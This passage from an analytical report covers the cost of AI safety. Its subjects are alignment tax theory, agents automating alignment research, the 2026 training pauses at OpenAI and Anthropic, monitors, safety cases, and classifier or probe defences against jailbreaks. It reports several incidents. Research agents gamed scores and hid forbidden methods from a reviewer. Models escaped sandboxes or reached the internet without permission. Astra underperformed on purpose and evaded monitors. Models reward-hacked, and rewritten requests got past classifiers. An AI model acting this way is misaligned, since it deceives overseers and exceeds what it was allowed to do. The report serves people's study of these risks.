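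Young proves the equation for the trade-off, given the assumption about directions. The split also follows mathematically, but only if unrelated features overlap roughly at random, and Young acknowledges that real models learn structured representations. The paper contains no experiments. Young predicts that as models grow, the tax will keep falling on some tasks and level off on others. Young suggests it may level off for persuasive writing, because persuading and manipulating people require the same skills. The same may be true of advanced chemistry, because it overlaps with knowledge of dangerous compounds. Both examples are plausible, but nobody has yet measured how the tax on these tasks changes with model size.

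Anthropic's early results fit the idea that the tax shrinks as models grow, and the losses Huang and colleagues found fit the idea that reasoning overlaps with safety more than other abilities do. Young lists the second match as a connection but says such matches are not evidence, because other theories would fit them too. The theory describes small changes to a model and its average behaviour, and Young expects a higher tax for training that has to withstand deliberate attacks. Young also notes that the theory can't show whether the chosen safety direction captures what people mean by safety.

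### Is the tax negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safety training can make a model more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which makes models better at tasks and conversation and also makes their answers less toxic. Every leading company uses it for the gains in capability, including some that seem to care little about alignment. If more safety methods also made models more capable, developers would adopt them to compete, without needing to be persuaded.

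InstructGPT and Anthropic's larger models support the argument when compared with base models. But a base model has been trained for neither helpfulness nor safety. Isolating how safety training affects capability requires comparing the finished model with one that had only the same helpfulness training. A reader of the essay made this objection, and predicted that telling raters to ignore harm and reward only helpfulness would either improve capability or leave it unchanged.

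Results from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that being helpful and avoiding harm are separate goals. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. A reward model trained mainly on one goal did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the goals often conflicted. Larger reward models learned both at once more easily, which makes a small alignment tax plausible but doesn't show that the tax is negative. InstructGPT usually did what its user asked even when the result could be harmful. When instructed to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Customers valued its ability to follow instructions, but Ouyang and colleagues warned that this ability also makes a model easier to misuse.

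Another commenter objected that a safety method can improve a model and still be a cost. If $1m of alignment work raises a model's score by two points, but $1m of ordinary development would have raised it by five, the company has given up three points. The essay replies that some alignment methods may be the cheapest way to improve certain abilities. That could be true of RLHF, but it has to be shown for each method.

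How much usefulness and safety overlap also depends on how one measures safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. Scores on many of the safety tests correlated highly with capability and with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore build a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety. Askell and colleagues had already found that larger models did somewhat better on a test they wrote themselves, even without an alignment prompt. They thought this probably affected their honesty questions the most.

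This partly supports the optimists. If a safety property improves as models become more capable, developers get it without paying extra, and it becomes cheaper at the same rate as capability. But some safety tests don't correlate with capability, and more knowledge doesn't make a model refuse to help with a crime. Developers have to pay separately for properties like this, and better scores on tests that track capability don't measure that cost.

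### Letting AI do the research

The largest recent change in cost concerns the researchers themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, asked whether models that already help to build their successors could do the same for alignment. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure:

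- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy);
- answering harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak;
- obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a given source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose (reward hacking);
- hiding uncertainty.

For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the literature, and then five more, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agents could read each other's results before trying again. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code and rejected any method that copied behaviour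 from a stronger model or used the test data.

The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. Moving from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale with a maximum of 1, for example, closes half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to improve on all of them, since a zero on any one made the total zero. Chen and colleagues also discarded methods that clearly reduced general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions.

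According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the capability check was fairly lenient, because it didn't include the competition mathematics or graduate-level science on which Huang and colleagues saw large losses.

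For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. On three of the seven failures, no human method both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed that. In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human methods 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people. Anthropic puts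 Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

For problems with a good test, the cost of searching for a training method has fallen a great deal. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding GPUs, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200 and produce one idea. Anthropic has published the software so that other developers can use it.

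In a further trial, a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, the automated audit described earlier, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls training on this set roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

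That number overstates the saving. Sonnet 5 could test each attempt against the same audit that decided the final score, and Anthropic's normal training covers far more than ten behaviours. The trial is also little evidence that weak models can correct much stronger ones, since the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's capability index (156 and 158). Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training more than tripled their model's rate of harmful answers, so the gains might not last.

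The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, most for resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score and some for hiding a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even honest agents could make errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much alignment research has no reliable test. A developer could then wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

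Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability where feedback is harder to get. Their agents could try 150 methods because each took half an hour to train, or about 75 hours in total on a single GPU. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each attempt took three days to judge, the same 150 attempts would take five agents three months.

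## Is the total cost of safety rising for the most capable models?

A frontier developer's total safety costs may rise even if correcting any one model gets cheaper, because the next model may have problems that the old methods don't cover. Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions describe how the total cost changes as a technology becomes more powerful.

### The shape of the curve

Let *C* be everything that people have spent so far on making a technology more capable, and let *S*(*C*) be the total safety spending needed by that point to keep the risk acceptable. If both are in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months, the safety tax at that level of capability is:

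*T*(*C*) = *S*(*C*) / *C*

Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to mix problems that people solve once with problems that keep returning, so that the tax peaks and then settles at a lower level. These invented numbers have that shape:

| Total spent on capability | Safety spending needed by then | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $0.1bn | 10% |
| $10bn | $5bn | 50% |
| $100bn | $20bn | 20% |
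| $1,000bn | $30bn | 3% |

The safety tax falls to 3% by the end, even though total spending on safety grows throughout and ends at 300 times its starting level. Rising safety spending therefore doesn't show that the tax is rising.

The curve also depends on how much risk people accept, since a stricter standard requires more spending at every level of capability. For a well-understood technology, the curves for different standards lie close together, because extra safety mostly means adding backups. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe. One developer could think a safety tax of 5% is enough while another thinks 50% is needed, and they might not learn who was right even after spending the money.

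### Why the peak might come in the middle

In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax for AI will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. He is writing about existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

He thinks AI systems about as capable as people would struggle to cause a disaster on that scale. They would find it hard to gain power of their own, or to run a secret AI laboratory, which would need an enormous amount of computing. A system that tried to steer its developer from the inside would have to keep fooling a company that was looking for such behaviour. Far more capable systems would be very dangerous, but by then developers would have had a lot of practice at aligning AI, and moderately superhuman systems might have worked out much of the theory. He also thinks it must be possible to design a mind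 that thinks usefully and safely and needs little supervision.

AI also differs from other technologies because it can do research on itself. If it speeds up capability research more than safety research, the tax rises. Suppose a company spends $10 on safety for every $100 on capability, and AI then makes each dollar spent on capability ten times as productive and each dollar spent on safety twice as productive. To keep the two kinds of work in the old proportion, the company has to spend $50 on safety for every $100 on capability. If the two productivity gains were swapped, it would need to spend only $2.

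Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons to expect capability research to pull ahead of safety research. Capability is easier to measure, and a good metric lets a machine try thousands of ideas without a person judging each one. Safety research may also need philosophical judgement about which directions are safe. He expects the gap to be widest in the middle period, when AI has automated some fields and not others. Before then, the speed of human researchers limits progress in every field, and afterwards strongly superhuman AI could probably automate whichever field people chose.

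Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture, and parts of it are weak. He admits that uneven automation could just as easily put safety research ahead, and that a new way of building AI could make earlier safety practice obsolete. The argument about safe minds shows at most that one could exist, which is little help in estimating the cost of finding one or checking that it is safe. The low initial safety tax applies only to existential risk. A company may have to spend heavily much earlier to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers.

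### What safety cost in time in 2026

Cotton-Barratt judges whether AI is superhuman by its ability at research and strategic planning. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, so 2026 probably came before the peak he describes in the cost of safety. That year is still the best available test of whether the cost is rising, because OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. Most of the stoppages came after models in tests or training reached the internet or other organisations' computers without permission.

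The main sources for the delays below are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The length of the September pause is from Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026), and the delay to pretraining is from InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

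| Company | What stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training of Claude Mythos Preview, sent back to an earlier stage | February | 3 days of training lost |
| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | April | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Announced 18 August | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | More than 2 weeks |
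| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | August | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models | August | Restarted by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of new advanced models | Reported 1 December | 6 weeks |

OpenAI's two general pauses total 25 days, or about 27% of the third quarter for any project affected by both. Open-weight models trailed the frontier on hacking by 4 to 7 months. If OpenAI's competitors kept working, the 25 days would equal between an eighth and a fifth of that gap.

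The rest of OpenAI's research slowed less. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued and that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But that number doesn't measure the size of the experiments, and researchers who can't start the biggest run may start many small ones.

Counting days also misses some of the loss. OpenAI did not restart the training run that set off the September pause. It planned a new one with more alignment training, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so it probably wasted some of the computation already used. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

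Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move alongside the changes that followed the July incidents, but Anthropic dates it to early April. Most teams had finished by early summer. If the engineers spent two to three months on this work, it took 25 to 38 years of engineering time, not counting the researchers.

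According to InfoCom, Anthropic also said that its six-week delay to pretraining was unrelated to any incident. If so, some of the cost in 2026 came from planned precautions and would have arisen without an incident.

### Why the review of training tasks fell behind

The April freeze is the clearest sign of safety work falling behind. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on *environments*, simulated tasks with a rule for scoring the result. If the rule has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it. Anthropic had moved from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment, but by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. People had to decide each flagged case, and the flaws accumulated.

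During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the system and flagged over 10% of its environments for faults ranging from loopholes to broken tasks. Anthropic could produce new tasks faster than people could decide whether the flagged ones were sound, which fits Cotton-Barratt's argument about automation. The rebuilt process still let some flawed tasks through because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

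To see what happens without such checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its *sandbox*, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, and attacked simulated systems belonging to the developer and to other organisations. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. Environment review is therefore probably worth paying for, and the amount needed grows with the number of environments.

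### Watching the models

OpenAI also pays to watch its models while they work. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which read the model's actions and available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

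This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, though the share varies a lot between tasks. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, such as a program that runs code. For Astra, it monitors every use of tools. At 20%, a company that spends $100m on running models with tools would pay $2m to monitor a tenth of that work and $20m to monitor all of it. As with classifiers, cheaper chips don't lower that percentage.

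Monitoring also depends on the model's written reasoning being informative. A model that writes "I'll change the test so that it passes" is easy to catch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being noticed, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, so its evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

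These results come from models instructed to hide, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning might draw fewer warnings even if it behaved no better. A more convincing test counted the models' actions. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security system. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

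Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5. Its offline monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, would have missed the most serious of the model's incidents because the model's reasoning led them to classify its environment as a simulation. Anthropic found that its newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

If written reasoning becomes less reliable, developers will need other ways to inspect a model, and OpenAI already says it has to develop such methods. A company would then be paying both for monitoring that catches less and for research into its replacement.

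OpenAI wants this problem to determine how fast companies proceed. In November 2026 it proposed industry-wide limits on capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. This would turn something like Cotton-Barratt's curve into a rule that requires a certain level of safety at each level of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company's models could therefore become much more capable without their perplexity reflecting it.

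### Evaluations that wear out

Developers also need evaluations to learn which safety measures a model requires, and they have to replace those evaluations as models become more capable. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, so the benchmark can't show how much better it could do on a harder test. Because OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the material in training, it built a new internal version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. That version will probably become less reliable too, once later models train on data that includes those flaws.

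Replacing a benchmark that has clear right answers is much easier than predicting whether a model will behave well in real use. Anthropic's pre-release evaluations did not predict misbehaviour as serious as what happened in its incidents. Afterwards the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but later learned that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to select 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. This found no further case as serious, but it required AI to read more text than any team of people could.

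Anthropic has since added evaluations modelled on the incidents. In one, the only way to finish a hacking exercise is to go outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. Anthropic can't tell how far the 30% figure applies to the real world, and it describes building evaluations that represent real use as an open research problem.

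Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts thought OpenAI's investigation of its July incident probably used $4m to $15m of computing. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. A company does not get a permanent test from either expense, but it can use what it learns in later tests.

### A written argument before each training run

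In September 2026 OpenAI proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documents be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers can't predict as they can for an aircraft.

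The guidelines ask for work at every stage of a training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes checks of the training data by AI agents and people, repeated attempts to break the sandbox, tamper-proof records and live monitoring. The guidelines also ask developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to stop if this passes a set threshold. The systems that grade a model's work should not see its reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its thinking. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the model's release or its use inside the company.

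Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could block the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Those responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Most of the cost is probably time, since a run has to wait until every reviewer has read the evidence and is satisfied. By November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process and said that its new requirements slowed model releases.

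A safety case also needs good evidence, much of which comes from monitors and evaluations. If models become harder to monitor, writing a convincing safety case will cost more or become impossible. That could lead to a longer pause or to managers accepting a weaker argument.

### Lasting costs or the price of learning?

Some of the 2026 costs look temporary. OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that models can learn to browse without reaching the internet. It also built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In September, the monitors noticed the problem within 15 minutes but the run continued for two and a half hours, Infobae reports. The offline world and the stop control will need upkeep, but OpenAI won't have to invent them again for the next model.

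Before resuming training in October, OpenAI also had its own models attack its defences by trying to reach the internet, cross an internal security boundary, or communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this took a vast amount of computing power and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service OpenAI had left connected. They found considerably fewer new flaws as the campaign went on.

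That pattern fits a learning cost, but it shows only that this generation of models was running out of flaws it could find. OpenAI warned that later models may find others. The September incident happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, and the company has not ruled out more pauses, 北京商报 reports.

The attack campaign also complicates Cotton-Barratt's claim that safety research is harder to automate. It is easy to score whether an agent escaped, so OpenAI could automate much of the search, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. Automated alignment research has also done well on failures that have a good test. It is much harder to score whether an evaluation represents real use, and people still have to judge that. Containment could therefore get cheaper while assessing a model's behaviour gets more expensive.

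The safety tax depends on how safety spending compares with capability spending, and the cost of training the best models has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. The cost of a one-off system such as the offline world shrinks as a share of that spending. Monitoring at a steady 20% adds a permanent cost, but once it covers everything, that cost grows only as fast as the computation being monitored. The tax keeps rising only if other safety costs grow more than 3.5-fold a year. The most likely to do so are new evaluations, investigations and human review, but neither company has published figures for these over time.

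The total cost of safety at the frontier therefore almost certainly rose in 2026, and the tax probably did too, since OpenAI extended monitoring to work it hadn't covered before. One year is too short to tell whether this was the start of Cotton-Barratt's peak, a permanent increase, or a burst of repairs. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, compared with 14 for the first, but it covered evaluation as well as training.

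The length of future pauses will be a poor guide, on its own, to the total cost of safety. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes slowing down as giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that starts its safety work early may need no pause, even if the work is very expensive. Another company may avoid a pause by lowering its standards.

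## Has it become cheaper to stop people misusing a hosted model?

A company that checks the requests to its hosted model and the model's answers uses extra computation and blocks some harmless requests by mistake. Researchers usually report the extra computation as an *overhead*, a share of the computation the model itself uses. The overhead of checking for the most dangerous requests has fallen from about 25% to about 1% in a year, at least at Anthropic.

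These checks mainly aim to stop a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden requests in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone who has to find a new way to trick the model at each step will probably fail at one of them, whereas a universal jailbreak gives that person, in effect, a model without safeguards.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

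*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes two classifiers built at Anthropic. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the model's answer as it is being written and can stop it at any token. Both were trained on examples that a language model generated from a *constitution*, a plain-English list of what users may ask for (such as an explanation of school chemistry) and what they may not (such as help getting restricted chemicals). To guard against a new danger, developers edit the list and generate new examples.

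The first prototype was secure but unusable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and roughly 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one. None got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version for everyday use. They based its classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one the classifiers protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests the system stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while Sonnet alone stopped 14%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of answering requests.

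Neither figure covers the full cost of guarding a model. Sharma and colleagues estimated the overhead from the cost per token on a sample of requests and assumed efficient software. The rules for this version covered only chemical weapons. When they applied the same methods to the prototype's broader rules, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

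### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on what it flags

Further testing exposed a weakness in the classifier that read only the model's answers, since an answer that looks harmless alone may be dangerous in context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with one *exchange classifier* that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

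To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues used a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive one. The cheap classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check, which the user doesn't notice.

Suppose the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. The first costs about a third of that and passes on about 10% of exchanges. The average cost of an exchange is then:

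1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.433

The first classifier accounts for 0.333 of the total cost of 0.433, or about 77%. Running the second classifier on everything would cost 1, so the cascade should be about 2.3 times cheaper. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier, but an updated second classifier alone would have been 3 times cheaper. The cascade itself therefore made the system 1.8 times cheaper, slightly less than the 2.3 these round numbers suggest.

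Making the first classifier almost free would save much more than having it pass on fewer exchanges. Cutting the share it passes on from 10% to 5% would lower the cost only from 0.433 to 0.383.

### Reusing the model's own calculations

While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*, at each of its layers. It normally uses them to choose the next token and then discards them. A *probe* is a very small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

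A probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses the model's own processing of the text. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

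A probe scores every token, so a single odd word could set it off. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens. They also adjusted the training so that a harmless opening didn't count as harmful because dangerous text followed. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe did nearly as well as the larger of the two separate classifiers, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

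The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the separate classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

Anthropic tested this system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a *shadow deployment*, which normally means that a system makes decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage. If the probe is free, the average cost in the units used above is 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.433, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

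| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

### What the percentages compare

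The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the old classifiers' cost, not the model's. The 40-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive design in the table. The final system is about 29 times cheaper than the old pair of classifiers.

The 3.5% is a share of the old pair's cost, so the overhead relative to the model is lower. If the old pair added 23.7%, the new overhead is 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. For the company that spends $100m a year answering requests, 1% is $1m, compared with $23.7m for the old pair.

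The fall in overhead from 23.7% to about 1% means that the checks got cheaper much faster than the model did. The comparison is loose because the first percentage is relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second to Opus 4.0. If a model costs a fifth as much to run as Opus 4.0 and sends the same share of traffic to the same separate classifier, the overhead is about 5%. The same safeguard can therefore add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheap model than to that of an expensive one.

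Refusals also fell by less than Anthropic's headline figure of 87%, which compares 0.05% with the original 0.38%. The old pair's rate in the table is 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%, and the two intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one. Even so, the final system refuses only 500 of every million requests.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the lowest rate in the table, but one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. At the old pair's rate, they would have found about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight. Experts outside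 the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

Testing has not become cheaper at the same rate. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system, compared with 4,720 for the 2025 prototype. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties for the prototype alone, nearly 5% of the cost of training a $2m model. Small firms can copy the published design, but a probe reads one particular model's activations, so each firm has to train and test its own.

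### The same design at Google and OpenAI

Google has also deployed probes to detect people using its Gemini models for hacking. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking a request with a probe costs over 10,000 times less than checking it with a language model. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, although the margins of error overlap.

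Hacking is harder to police than chemical weapons because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary programming requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions. Flash, the more expensive check, wrongly flagged 14% of those security questions. If a company blocked every flagged question, it would hinder some of the people who fix vulnerable software.

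Probes also failed on requests unlike those in their training. One design trained only on short requests missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. Training on long requests reduced this to about 1%, but made training 22 times more expensive. Kramár and colleagues got most of the benefit more cheaply by changing how the probe combines its scores for different parts of the text. The probe they selected missed 3% of attacks in long requests after training only on short ones.

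The checks worked less well when another model rewrote harmful requests to get past them. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Some safeguards still use a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a system in which small, fast classifiers select content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then judges it against a written policy. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing. If that total includes the main model's own work, safety reasoning used up to about 19% as much computing as the main model.

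Part of this expense may be temporary. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing, then adjusts as it learns how people use the product. Safety Reasoner also covers more than Anthropic's classifiers, including images and video, and a reasoning model can apply a new policy immediately, whereas an ordinary classifier needs retraining. The 1% overhead therefore covers only a few well-defined dangers, and a company that polices everything its users do may need many times more computing.

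OpenAI has released two open-weight models that work in the same way, so other companies can use them without building their own. OpenAI warns that they are slow and need a lot of computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

### How far the cost can be concentrated

A cascade is a practical version of the argument for concentrating the safety tax on the riskiest actions. If a share *f* of actions needs treatment that makes them *k* times as expensive, the overhead is:

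overhead = *f* × (*k* − 1)

In the earlier example, making 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much adds 0.001 × 99, or about 10%, to the total cost. Measures that would be too expensive to use on every action, such as having several models check it or asking a person to approve it, can therefore be affordable when used on only a few.

The overhead rises quickly if the first check flags more than that. Anthropic's probe flags 5.5% of traffic, and spending 100 times the usual amount on all of that traffic would add about 545% to the total cost. Anthropic can afford to flag so much because its second check costs far less than the model's answer. To use very expensive checks, a company would need a first stage that flags much less traffic, or several stages that narrow it down.

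A first check that sends fewer requests to the second check misses more dangerous ones. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the first check catches 90% of the dangerous ones. If the second check catches 99% of the dangerous requests that reach it, the system stops 891. Spending ten times as much to raise the second check to 99.9% would stop only 899, because the other 100 never reach it. Lowering the first check's threshold would catch some of those, but it would also send more harmless requests to the expensive second check.

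Concentrating monitoring on a few places should work better against accidents than against misuse. A company can let only a few of its own processes touch a critical system and watch those closely, but it can't organise its users' requests this way, and people who want help with a crime have a reason to make their requests look ordinary. Limiting the most dangerous abilities to approved customers partly solves this problem, because the company no longer has to recognise a dangerous request from its text alone.

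### What it takes to break the safeguards

A cheaper safeguard is an improvement only if it still resists attack. The UK's AISI tests safeguards by attacking them and recording how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and a public method to break the first system's safeguards on requests related to biological weapons. The second system took over 7 hours to break, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

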